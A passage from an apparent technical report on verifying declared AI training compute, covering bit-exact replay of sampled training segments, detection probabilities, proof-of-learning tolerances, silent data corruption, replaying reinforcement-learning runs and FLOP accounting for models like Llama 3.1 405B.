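A verifier that has the right type of chip will usually have fewer chips than the prover. One chip can do the work of many, one after another. It computes the gradient for the text that the first chip processed, then does the same for the second chip, and so on. It should process the text in the same portions as the original chips, so that the library chooses the same kernels. It then has to add the gradients in the same order as the original run.

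OPEN-1B's replay program does this for training on six machines with eight chips each. Within a machine, the original cluster adds the eight chips' gradients in order of chip number, so the verifier only needs to keep a running total. Between machines, the cluster adds gradients in pairs, as in the tree described earlier. With four machines, the sum is $(A + B) + (C + D)$, where each letter is one machine's gradient.

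The verifier computes $A$ and $B$ and replaces both with $A+B$. It then computes $C$ and $D$, adds them together, and adds the two sums. It never needs to store more than three gradients at once. With $n$ machines, where $n$ is a power of two, the maximum is $\log_2 n + 1$, so for eight machines the verifier needs to store at most four gradients instead of eight.

The saving is much bigger for a frontier model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 405 billion parameters by dividing each batch among 128 groups of chips, each holding a full copy of the model. One gradient in FP32 takes 1.62 terabytes. Storing all 128 would take 207 terabytes, but with pairwise addition the verifier needs space for only eight, or about 13 terabytes. Most of this can stay on disk, because the verifier adds only two gradients at a time.

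A ring is less convenient, because the sums for different parts of the gradient start at different groups. The sum that starts at group 50 must add groups 50 to 128 before groups 1 to 49. The verifier can either store many of the early gradients or roughly double the computation by going through all the groups twice.

The verifier also needs enough memory for the model. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the 4.9-terabyte checkpoint and the gradient together take about 6.5 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 81 H100s before counting intermediate results. A verifier with fewer chips could move data in and out of slower memory, but the replay would take longer.

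Replaying on fewer chips takes proportionally longer, because the total arithmetic stays the same. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a step on 16 million tokens takes about 6 seconds on 16,384 chips, 95 seconds on 1,024, and 13 minutes on 128. A segment of 100 steps would take 2.6 hours on 1,024 chips or 21 hours on 128. These figures leave out the time chips spend communicating, but they suggest that a verifier with under 1% of the prover's chips could replay a short segment in about a day.

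OPEN-1B is small enough to replay on a single chip. Based on its reported speed on one eight-chip machine, a step of 4.7 million tokens would take one H100 about 15 minutes, and the 100 steps between two released checkpoints would take about a day. But Rhyner and colleagues point out that OPEN-1B doesn't report replaying the training on a different number of chips. Its developers have released the replay program, so others can test the claim.

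Using an order that a smaller cluster can reproduce also slows the prover's training. In OPEN-1B's tests, its fixed-order all-reduce took 1.13 times as long as Nvidia's usual one with two machines, 1.59 times with four and 3.54 times with six. The jump at six is mainly because machines don't pair up evenly when their number isn't a power of two. The sums between machines took 2.6 seconds of a step of about 22 seconds. The slowdown could grow on larger clusters, because each machine sends the whole gradient once for every level of pairing, which is seven times with 128 groups. In a ring, each machine sends the equivalent of about two gradients however many groups there are.

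OPEN-1B did not use tensor parallelism. If a run does use it, a verifier with fewer chips would have to cut each matrix multiplication that was split across chips into the original pieces and add the partial results in the original order, in every layer. CertiSum avoids this because its sums are exact. With it, Rhyner and colleagues changed the degree of tensor parallelism on AMD chips and still got identical training states.

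## Sampling segments and deciding whether they match

Replaying all of a training run like Llama 3.1 405B's would take nearly three years on 1,024 chips, so the verifier has to replay a sample of segments and infer the rest.

After the prover has committed to the transcript, including every checkpoint, the verifier picks random segments that the prover can't predict. The prover hands over the starting checkpoint and the batches for each chosen segment, and the verifier checks them against the published hashes before replaying the steps. Neighbouring segments share a checkpoint, so the prover can't use one version to end a segment and another to begin the next.

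### How many segments to replay

Call a segment false if replaying it from its first checkpoint doesn't give its second, and let $f$ be the fraction of segments that are false. One random pick misses the false segments with probability $1-f$, and $k$ independent picks all miss with probability $(1-f)^k$. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-f)^k$$

| Segments replayed | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
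|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 230 | 90% | 21% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 2,302 | over 99.9% | 90% |

The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula, so 230 replays are enough for a 90% chance of catching 1% falsification in a run of any size. How much compute those replays take depends on how long the segments are. If Llama 3.1 405B had trained on 16 million tokens at every step, it would have taken about 975,000 steps, or 9,750 segments of 100 steps. Replaying 230 of them would take 2.4% of the original compute, or about 25 days on 1,024 chips. With segments of 1,000 steps, the same confidence would take more than a fifth of the original compute. But shorter segments need more storage. At 4.9 terabytes per checkpoint, 9,750 checkpoints take about 48,000 terabytes, compared with 4,800 for the longer segments.

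A modest chance of detection may be enough to deter some provers. The prover in the earlier example, which would lose ten times as much from exposure as it could gain by cheating, would be deterred by any chance above about 9%. Replaying a hundred segments would give a chance just above that even if only 0.1% of segments were false.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested random replay on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their system replays each training step with a probability of 1% during the run, so it should catch a single invalid step 1% of the time and at least one of 230 invalid steps 90% of the time. The measured detection rates matched the theory almost exactly, and the system slowed training of the largest model by at most 19%. But the replays happen on the trainer's own machines, under a checking program that Liu and Sharma assume the trainer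 can't forge or alter. A verifier facing a hostile state would have little reason to accept that assumption.

### When one false segment is enough

A prover can hide a lot of compute in very few false segments. In the earlier example, a developer trained on 15.6 trillion tokens but declares 4 trillion. It could submit genuine checkpoints from the first 4 trillion tokens and replace the last one with the finished model. Of the 2,500 segments in this transcript, 2,499 would replay perfectly, and the remaining one would hide about three-quarters of the compute.

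If only one segment is false and the verifier never picks the same segment twice, its chance of finding the false one is the share of segments it replays. With 230 replays out of 2,500, that is 9.2%. A 90% chance would require replaying 90% of the declared run, and changing the segment length wouldn't reduce that.

A jump like this is easy to spot. The verifier can measure how far the weights moved in each segment without replaying anything, then replay the outliers. When Choi and colleagues simulated such a transcript by switching from one training run to another after the ninth checkpoint, the change in the weights rose abruptly at the switch. The prover could make the jump less visible by spreading it over many segments, but all of those segments would then be false. If it used 25 of the 2,500 segments, 1% would be false, and 230 random replays would catch at least one of them about 90%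 of the time.

A verifier should therefore replay a random sample of segments as well as any segments with unusually large weight changes. Finding the large changes requires examining every checkpoint.

### Accepting a near match

All of this assumes that the verifier can tell a false segment from a true one. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, studied this problem for ownership disputes and assumed that hardware noise would prevent an exact match. In their scheme, the prover saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The verifier replays a segment and accepts it if the distance between the replayed and saved weights is below a tolerance (which they call δ and Choi and colleagues call ε). The verifier replays the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, rather than a random sample, because honest changes tend to be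 small and a forger's errors should be easiest to see in large ones.

The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest replay and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. Jia and colleagues measured both for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, which they trained for 200 passes over 50,000 images. The largest replay error was about 0.1% of the distance between independent models when they replayed one step at a time, and 96% when they replayed the whole run from the start. The full replay ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would, so no tolerance could have worked. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced the 96% to 57%, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The settings made no clear difference for the larger ResNet-50.

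With a checkpoint after roughly every pass through the data, or 390 steps, the error stayed well below the distance between independent models. Jia and colleagues concluded that the method was practical if the segments were short enough.

Later papers, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), presented attacks that defeated the original test. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the weakness to nondeterminism, which forces the verifier to tolerate errors that a forger can exploit. The distance between independently trained models is also a generous upper limit for that tolerance, because it helps a verifier recognise unrelated training, but a forger will try to stay within the tolerance.

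### Choosing the tolerance

Choi and colleagues' tolerance, as mentioned earlier, is relative to how far the weights moved. Let $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ be the saved checkpoints at the start and end, and $\hat{W}_i$ the result of the replay. The segment passes if

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)} < \varepsilon$$

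The denominator is the average of the distances that the verifier's weights and the prover's weights travelled.

Suppose the weights move about 10 units in a segment. Honest replays usually end 0.1 units from the saved checkpoint, but in 1% of segments they end 0.3 units away. The ratio is then usually 0.01 and sometimes 0.03. If the verifier sets ε at 0.02, it will wrongly reject 1% of honest segments. If it replays 230 segments, the sampling formula gives an honest prover a 90% chance of failing at least once. To keep that chance to 5%, the verifier must reject no more than about one honest segment in 4,500, so it needs to know the noise well enough to predict very rare errors.

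A loose tolerance leaves room for forgery. With ε at 0.1, a saved checkpoint can be about 1 unit away from the correct result and still pass. The next replay starts from the prover's checkpoint, not the verifier's, so the prover gets a new allowance in every segment. Over 1,000 segments, the allowances add up to about 1,000 units, which is as far as honest training moves in 100 segments. A forger probably couldn't use all of this, since it would have to steer every small deviation in a useful direction.

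There is also no standard value for the tolerance ε. Jia and colleagues say the verifier has to calibrate it beforehand, because it depends on the hardware, model, data, learning settings and distance between checkpoints. If the verifier relies on the prover for that information, a dishonest prover can exaggerate its noise to get a wider tolerance. Comparing the weights after every step would keep honest errors very small, but Srivastava and colleagues calculate that this would take more than 140 times the storage of their own method, which records rounding directions.

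### Looking for traces of recent data

Choi and colleagues still use a tolerance when they replay a segment, but their Proof-of-Training-Data protocol adds tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. These tests check whether the checkpoints fit the data order, which the prover must derive from a hash of the whole dataset. They rely on the observation that just after a language model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen. This advantage gradually fades as training continues.

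For a passage $d$ and weights $W$, they define memorisation as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

If the average loss on the held-out text is 3.0 and the loss on the passage is 2.9, memorisation is 0.1. The held-out text consists of the last examples in the fixed order, so the prover can't choose convenient ones. In most of the tests, the verifier measures how much memorisation rises from one checkpoint to the next. The rise should be greatest for passages the model has just trained on.

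To check the order, the verifier samples passages from a segment and counts how many show a larger rise than the median for the whole dataset. If the claimed order were unrelated to the real one, about half would exceed the median. If 65 out of 100 do, the chance of a count at least that high with an unrelated order is about 0.2%.

Another test looks for declared data that the prover secretly skipped. By definition, 10% of held-out passages fall in the bottom tenth of the held-out results. Suppose only 1% of the passages in an honest segment fall that low. If the prover skipped half of the segment's data, the skipped half would look like held-out text, and the share would rise to

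$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 5.5\%$$

Dividing by the 10% for held-out text gives 0.55, so the prover skipped at most 55% of the data. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 10% for the honest segment. In both cases, the verifier needs a replay to confirm that any data is missing.

The tests take only about 1.3% of the training compute. The verifier computes four sets of losses, each on a sample of 1% of the training passages, using only forward passes, which take about a third as much compute as training steps.

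The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of false transcript:

| What the simulated prover did | Result of the memorisation tests | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joined two different training runs | Memory of earlier segments stops abruptly at the join | Unusually large weight change |
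| Invented checkpoints by mixing the weights of two real ones | The usual memorisation pattern is missing | Loss on held-out text can look normal |
| Added undeclared data to one segment (50% more of the same kind, or 5% from GitHub) | No difference | Unusually large weight change, and a mismatch on replay |
| Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's declared data | Skipping was consistently distinguishable from honest training | A replay can confirm it |

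Checking compute mostly means looking for undeclared data, because a prover that wants to stay under a threshold will report less training than it did. The memorisation tests can't detect undeclared data, since the verifier doesn't have the passages to test. Liu and Sharma also found the method unreliable for added data in their own comparison. If the prover adds data to every segment, all the weight changes grow and none looks unusual. The protocol therefore always includes some random replays.

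Srivastava and colleagues object that the method depends on models temporarily overfitting to recent data, which "may not always hold true". The evidence so far favours Choi and colleagues, who saw this overfitting in published checkpoints of the Pythia language models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. It was clearer in the larger models. But these models are hundreds of times smaller than frontier models, and the effect seemed to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. Choi and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and say that models trained on the same data many times, as image models often are, may need different tests. If the effect were missing in an honest run, the verifier would have to replay many more segments, and the tests would save little work.

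### What an exact match adds

With bit-exact replay, the verifier doesn't need a tolerance ε and only checks whether the hashes match. There is no noise for the verifier to calibrate or the prover to exaggerate, and small deviations can't build up across segments because none are allowed in any segment.

If both parties have hashed the weights after every step, they can also find where their results diverged. Srivastava and colleagues adapt a search procedure that other researchers developed for blockchains. The parties compare the hashes at the middle of the disputed segment, then at the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. In a segment of 1,024 steps, ten comparisons identify the first step where the results differ. A judge with little computing power can then recompute that one step to see who is right. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for a million steps take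 up only 32 megabytes.

An exact match doesn't rule out the spoofed transcripts described earlier, which use secretly trained starting weights or artificial data. Shavit's Proof-of-Training-Transcript therefore requires more than a matching replay. A program that loads extra weights from a file and adds them to the model will also replay exactly, because a replay repeats whatever the program does.

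Fixing the seed in advance addresses the starting weights and largely addresses the artificial data, but someone also has to inspect the code. Liu and Sharma make this easier by extracting the compiled training step as a closed program that can't draw on anything outside its declared inputs. That limits where a prover can hide something, but the prover could still hide it in the program itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists how to test for code and data designed to fool a partial replay as an open research problem.

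### When an honest segment fails

Exact comparison also fails honest segments in which a chip made an error. Once training is deterministic, the main remaining cause of these failures is silent data corruption, in which chип errors go unreported. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), it usually comes from hidden hardware defects that show up only under certain conditions or after enough wear. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) adds that the heavy load of language model training can trigger defects that factory tests would probably miss.

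Large developers encounter this regularly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption, according to *LLM-PRISM*, which also cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 chips with 37 interruptions from silent corruption or other numerical problems, such as results that were not valid numbers. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines.

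These figures include only the problems that somebody noticed. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, the loss on faulty machines stayed close to normal while the weights drifted from the correct ones. A developer watching the loss might never notice the corruption, but an exact replay of an affected segment would fail to match.

The reported rates allow a rough estimate of false alarms. In the 405-billion-parameter run, with 9,750 segments over about 67 days, one event every week or two would mean five to ten events. If each corrupts one segment, a verifier that replays 230 segments has an 11–20% chance of picking at least one corrupted segment. The verifier's own chips can fail too. Its replays involve as much work as the segments it sampled, so if its chips are equally reliable, the chance of at least one mismatch rises to about 20–36%.

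The estimate depends heavily on how long a fault lasts. If a defective machine corrupted training for a whole day each time, 7–14% of segments would be wrong, and the sample would contain about 16 to 33 of them. Longer segments also make the sample more likely to include a corrupted one. With 1,000 steps per segment and only one corrupted segment per fault, the chance would be more than 70%.

The prover can reduce the problem by catching errors during training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes recomputing the latest step whenever an update looks suspicious. This worked well on models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. But the method is meant to catch errors that could harm the model, and harmless errors also make an exact replay fail. The detector in *TrainSDC* (2026) raised one false alarm in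 1,628 fault-free steps, a rate that would add less than 0.1% to the compute used for training. It caught 71% of the faults injected into a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 63% of those injected into a smaller Qwen model. It caught just over 40% of the smallest faults, which changed only ten numbers.

When a segment fails, the verifier should replay it again on different machines:

| Result of the further replays | Most likely explanation |
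|---|---|
| They match the prover's checkpoint | A fault in the verifier's first replay |
| They differ from one another | The verifier's setup is not deterministic, or several of its chips are faulty |
| They match one another but not the prover's checkpoint | A fault in the original run, an incomplete record, or a false claim |

Choi and colleagues suggest something similar for inexact replays. The verifier repeats the segment several times and checks that the results lie close together and that the prover's checkpoint is a clear outlier.

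If the replays all match each other but not the prover's result, the verifier has to look for signs that a fault caused the mismatch. The prover can rerun the work on the machines it originally used. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* describes a deterministic test for this, which repeats the same training on one machine and should produce the same checkpoint every time. If a machine fails, that supports the prover's explanation that a fault was responsible. Passing is only weak evidence that the machine is sound, because some defects appear only occasionally.

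Several mismatches are more suspicious than one. If ten of the 9,750 segments contain independent faults, a sample of 230 will include two or more of them only about 2% of the time, and three or more about 0.2% of the time. But real faults often come from the same few machines, so several mismatches close together are less suspicious than these figures imply, especially if they all involve the same machine.

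The size of the error matters most for a compute claim. An unnoticed hardware fault in a 100-step segment would probably leave the weights fairly close to the correct result, whereas a jump that hides months of training would leave them far from it. A dishonest prover can always blame a jump on a bad chip, so the verifier shouldn't accept a hardware fault as the explanation when the weights moved much further in one segment than in its neighbours.

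## Reinforcement learning and other training that is harder to replay

Pre-training is the easiest kind of training to replay, because the text exists before the run starts. Developers use reinforcement learning (RL) after pre-training to improve a model's reasoning and its ability to carry out tasks. In RL, the model writes its own training text during the run, so the prover can't commit to the data in advance.

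### How an RL run makes its data

RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for large RL runs, describes a typical setup. An inference program, the rollout engine, runs the model to generate several attempts at a task, such as fixing a bug. If the task involves tools, the model issues commands in an isolated environment, reads the output and continues. A grader, often a set of automatic tests, gives each attempt a score, called the reward. A separate program, the trainer, then changes the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely and sends the new weights to the rollout engine.

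GRPO, a popular training method, judges each attempt against the others at the same task. In its simplest form, the attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25. The trainer raises the probability of the tokens in the first attempt, which has an advantage of 0.75, and lowers it for the others, which each have an advantage of −0.25. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

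Alternating between generating answers and training on them leaves many chips idle, so large runs often do both at once on separate chips. RadixArk trained a 744-billion-parameter model on coding tasks this way. In such runs, the rollout engine, which generates the answers, can receive new weights in the middle of an answer. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that different parts of one answer can therefore come from different versions of the model.

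Timing also affects which attempts the trainer uses. RadixArk's software drops a group if one of its attempts takes too long, if a filter rejects the group (typically because all its rewards are equal), or if the weights that generated it are too old by the time the trainer collects it. Two runs with the same seeds could therefore train on different data just because one machine was slower.

### Recording the text and replaying the updates

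The verifier can still replay the weight updates without generating the text again, because the attempts are ordinary training data once the prover has saved them. The prover commits to each batch as the trainer uses it, and the verifier later replays segments as in pre-training.

Each batch needs a fuller record than in pre-training. The record has to include the rewards, the version of the weights that generated each token, and the exact tokens, because converting text back into tokens can split the words differently. Many methods also use the probability that the old weights assigned to each token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that some trainers recompute these probabilities and others take them from the rollout engine. If they come from the rollout engine, the prover has to record them too.

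A match shows that the updates followed from the recorded text, but not that the model generated that text. The verifier therefore picks some attempts, loads the weights that supposedly generated them, and tests whether those weights would have produced the same tokens. Replaying a segment exactly recreates every version of the weights along the way, so the prover doesn't have to save them all. If the weights changed in the middle of an answer, the verifier needs both versions and has to know whether the engine kept the keys and values computed with the old one.

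Checking an answer takes less time than writing it, because a model writes one token at a time but can read a finished answer in a single pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that reading often has three to five times the throughput of writing.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes an RL run that already divided the work like this. Untrusted machines in many places generated attempts, validators checked them with a method called TOPLOC, and separate machines trained on the attempts that passed. These checks protected the trainer from dishonest contributors, but a treaty verifier would have to distrust the trainer as well.

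### Tools, rewards and discarded attempts

The verifier often can't check what outside tools returned. A web search the model ran in March, for example, may give different results in June. A prover could also disguise a larger, undeclared model as a tool and train on answers that draw on its replies. The weight updates would replay exactly, and the tokens written by the declared model would pass their test, but the total would leave out the larger model's compute.

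Tools that run inside a sealed environment are easier to check. The prover can commit to a copy of the environment, and the verifier can rerun the commands and tests, although outputs that contain times or random numbers may differ. If another AI model assigns the rewards, the verifier can also test samples of that model's work. For human ratings and live websites, the verifier has only the prover's record, unless an independent party also kept one.

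Discarded attempts use compute but never reach the trainer. A prover could also abuse the filters by generating many attempts, keeping the ones it likes and claiming the rest timed out. The prover should therefore commit to discarded attempts too, with the reason for dropping each one, so that the verifier can include them in its samples. Fixing the random seeds in advance would stop the prover from trying many seeds and reporting only one. For instance, the prover could be required to derive them from the task number and a published value.

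### Batch-invariant kernels

An exact test requires the verifier to reproduce the rollout engine's results bit for bit. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed how hard this is with ordinary software. The company gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

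The main cause was the varying number of requests the server processed together. This batch size can change which kernel runs and how it divides up a sum. A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for a given token in the same order, whatever the batch size.

For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab used one kernel configuration for all batch sizes, which reduced speed by about 20%. Attention is harder because its sums grow with the length of the text. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 when it needs four processors, but use fewer pieces when the chip is busier. The invariant version fixes the piece size at, for example, 256 tokens, which gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232 however busy the chip is.

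With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. But generating another set of 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model took 42 seconds instead of 26, or about 62% longer, even after the company had improved the attention kernel. LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang inference program, reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). DeepSeek also uses batch-invariant kernels in its V4 model.

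The prover could avoid this slowdown by recording the batch size at every forward pass, as Cankaya proposes. But the verifier would then have to reproduce the original passes, including slow token-by-token generation. With suitable batch-invariant kernels, processing a finished answer in one pass gives the same bits as generating it token by token, so the verifier can do an exact test at the speed of the single pass.

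LMSYS also combined its inference software with a deterministic trainer and ran RL twice on Qwen3-8B. The two runs produced identical curves, which suggests that even the generation in an RL run can be repeatable, although identical curves are weaker evidence than identical hashes of the weights. The software didn't yet support mixture-of-experts models or splitting a matrix multiplication across more than two chips.

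### Getting the trainer and the rollout engine to agree

Even if the trainer and rollout engine are each deterministic, they can assign different probabilities to the same token with identical weights, because they usually have different kernels. The difference is small on average. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured 0.0008 nats per token (roughly the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) when a model trained on its own text with guidance from another model. But in the *Zero-Mismatch Reference* experiments, which compared probabilities using a model with at most 8 billion parameters, the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7 for the most extreme tokens.

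These differences can ruin a training run, so developers have their own reason to remove them. The same researchers built a rollout engine, VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with VeXact and with an ordinary engine. The average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 with the ordinary engine, but kept rising with VeXact and reached 0.753.

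Making inference and training agree exactly slows RL down. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes matching the vLLM inference program to the TorchTitan trainer, operation by operation. RL on a 1.7-billion-parameter model then took 2.4 times as long. The test alternated between generating and training on a single machine, a setup the developers say is uncommon in large runs.

Large models add another complication, because the rollout engine may split each matrix multiplication among several chips while the trainer doesn't. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) solves this by adding the partial results in the same pairwise tree, like the one described earlier, however many chips share the work.

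Agreement would make the verifier's work much easier. Replaying an update already runs the generated text through the model, so the verifier could check the tokens against the recorded seeds in the same pass. This only works if the same weights generated the text and process it in the replay, which asynchronous runs rarely ensure. *Score Centering* argues that developers who want to keep their chips busy should make training tolerate old weights rather than try to eliminate them, so commercial incentives alone may not lead to exact agreement.

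### Testing generation without an exact match

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", is a statistical test for cases where the bits don't match. It relies on the way inference programs choose tokens. The model gives each possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, called a logit. The program adds random noise $g_i$, multiplied by a temperature $T$ that controls how varied the text is:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

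It then picks the token with the highest $z_i$. A verifier with the same seed can reproduce the noise exactly, so only the logits can differ. If the verifier would have picked $\hat{t}$ and the prover reported $t^*$, the test score is

$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$$

The score is zero when the verifier and the prover agree on the token. Suppose the verifier computes 5.31 for one token and 5.30 for another, and the prover reports the second. That gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding, but a gap of 2 would be much more suspicious. The verifier limits the effect of extreme gaps and averages the scores over many tokens.

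Karvonen and colleagues tested this on two 8-billion-parameter models and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. More than 98% of tokens matched between honest setups. The test also separated honest generation almost perfectly from several faulty kinds:

| Fault | Tokens needed for reliable detection, for the 8-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | About 300 |
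| Wrong random seed | 100–500 |
| Stored keys and values compressed to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 |

They also tried a version that compares short fingerprints of the model's internal values, which detected 4-bit weights after only two tokens. However, fingerprints can't show that the model generated the text, because a prover could produce the text another way, run it through the declared model and submit genuine fingerprints. TOPLOC has the same weakness. The token test is therefore more useful for RL, because text from another source would rarely match the tokens that the seed determines.

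The results were weaker for the mixture-of-experts model when the honest examples came from different types of chip. The basic test could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a fault that chose randomly between the two most probable tokens 1% of the time. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps restored good detection, as did using the same hardware and software as the provider.

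The verifier also needs the weights, the seeds and the exact procedure for choosing tokens. The researchers didn't test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. They mostly simulated mistakes and cost-cutting, not a state trying to hide computation. Cankaya points out that statistical tests can limit, but not eliminate, the capacity a prover might hide within the permitted error.

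### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has layers that contain many small networks, called experts. In each of these layers, a router scores the experts for each token, and the model uses only the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied for the last spot, a difference in the last bit of a score can change which one the model uses, and so change the output substantially.

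In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 math problems with SGLang, then ran the same text through a trainer to measure how often the routers chose different experts. About 10% of the routers' selections differed, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer.

This makes approximate checks less reliable, but it doesn't affect a bit-exact replay, since identical bits lead to identical choices. Ma and colleagues recorded which experts the rollout engine chose and made the trainer use the same ones. This slowed training by 3.45% but halved the average disagreement between the two programs, bringing it almost to the level of a model without experts. RadixArk's software includes this feature, so some developers may already have the records a verifier would want.

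A verifier shouldn't accept recorded routing choices without checking them, because a dishonest prover could use them to steer the computation. The verifier can recompute the router's scores and accept a recorded expert that differs from its own result only if the two experts' scores were nearly tied. In some models each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, so one token's route depends on the others in the batch. The verifier then has to reproduce the whole batch to check a single answer.

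### Training in several data centres

Replay can still be exact when training is spread across several sites, but the prover has to record more. If all sites contribute to every update, the prover has to fix the order in which it adds their gradients, just as it does for machines in one building. If the sites use different types of chip, the verifier needs each type or one of the cross-chip methods described earlier.

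Some methods reduce communication between sites by letting each one train separately for many steps before combining the results. This could help the verifier, which could replay one site's steps with a fraction of the total hardware and check the combination separately. If sites send their updates whenever they finish, the prover also has to record when each update arrived and which weights it was computed from.

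RL is easier to spread across sites than pre-training, because the sites that generate text can exchange text and weights with the trainer without combining gradients. *INTELLECT-2* used this setup and generated some of the text on consumer-grade chips. The verifier would still need access to every site or reliable records from it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave RL, mixture-of-experts models and multi-site training out of their current scheme, but they expect to add them without redesigning it.

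### How much a check limited to pre-training would miss

There is little public evidence on RL's share of frontier training compute. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that pre-training still used the largest single share, but gave no percentage. They also described RL as increasingly important for frontier capability. Their scheme covers only pre-training, so the claim about pre-training's share supports their choice to start there.

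Even a modest amount of RL could matter near a legal threshold. If pre-training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and RL made up 20% of the total, the whole run would reach 10^25 FLOP. If RL took almost as much compute as pre-training, the total would approach 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a verifier that checked only pre-training would miss nearly half of it.

Replaying the weight updates would recover part of the missing compute. By the estimate used earlier, a dense model needs about $2N$ FLOP to generate a token and $6N$ to train on it. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic if the trainer uses every generated token once, and half if it uses only one token in three. *INTELLECT-2* reports that inference made up most of the compute in its setup, though that may partly be because chips generate text inefficiently and can be busy for a long time while doing relatively few operations.

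## Adding up the compute of a declared run

A replay shows whether a run matches its transcript, but legal thresholds are set in FLOP, so the verifier needs the run's total as well. The verifier uses the model's shape and the batch size to calculate how many operations each training step needs, then adds these up over all the steps in the transcript. Replaying sampled segments helps confirm that the recorded shape and batches were the ones used.

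### The operations in one step

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B. The model represents each token as 16,384 numbers and passes them through 126 layers, each with seven large matrices. After the last layer, an output matrix produces a score for each of 128,256 possible next tokens.

| Matrices | Size of each | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: query and output | 16,384 × 16,384 | 537 million per layer |
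| Attention: key and value | 16,384 × 1,024 | 34 million per layer |
| Feed-forward block: three matrices | 16,384 × 53,248 | 2,617 million per layer |
| All 126 layers together | | 401.6 billion |
| Output matrix | 16,384 × 128,256 | 2.1 billion |

The table of token vectors holds another 2.1 billion weights, which brings the model to just under 406 billion. The chips only look up rows in this table, so the FLOP count excludes it. At 6 FLOP per weight, the other matrices need 2.42 × 10^12 FLOP per token.

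The $6ND$ formula leaves out the work of comparing positions in attention. In a text of $s$ tokens, the average token attends to about $s/2$ positions. For each position, a layer of width $d$ spends about $2d$ FLOP comparing the query with the key and another $2d$ mixing in the value. This comes to $2sd$ per token in the forward pass and three times as much in the whole step. With $L$ layers and texts of 8,192 tokens (an assumed length), the total per token is

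$$6sdL = 6 \times 8{,}192 \times 16{,}384 \times 126 \approx 1.0 \times 10^{11}$$

This adds about 4%. If a step covers 16 million tokens, as assumed earlier, it needs 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, compared with 3.9 × 10^19 from the simple formula.

With texts of 131,072 tokens, attention would add 67%, so the simple formula would seriously underestimate the compute. The European Commission's guidelines allow the formula for "large" dense models. A footnote defines these as models with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens they process at once, which is true of practically every language model. For a model shaped like Llama that processes $s$ tokens at once, attention adds a fraction of about $s/12d$, where $d$ is the model's width, so the footnote should probably have used $d$ instead of the number of parameters.

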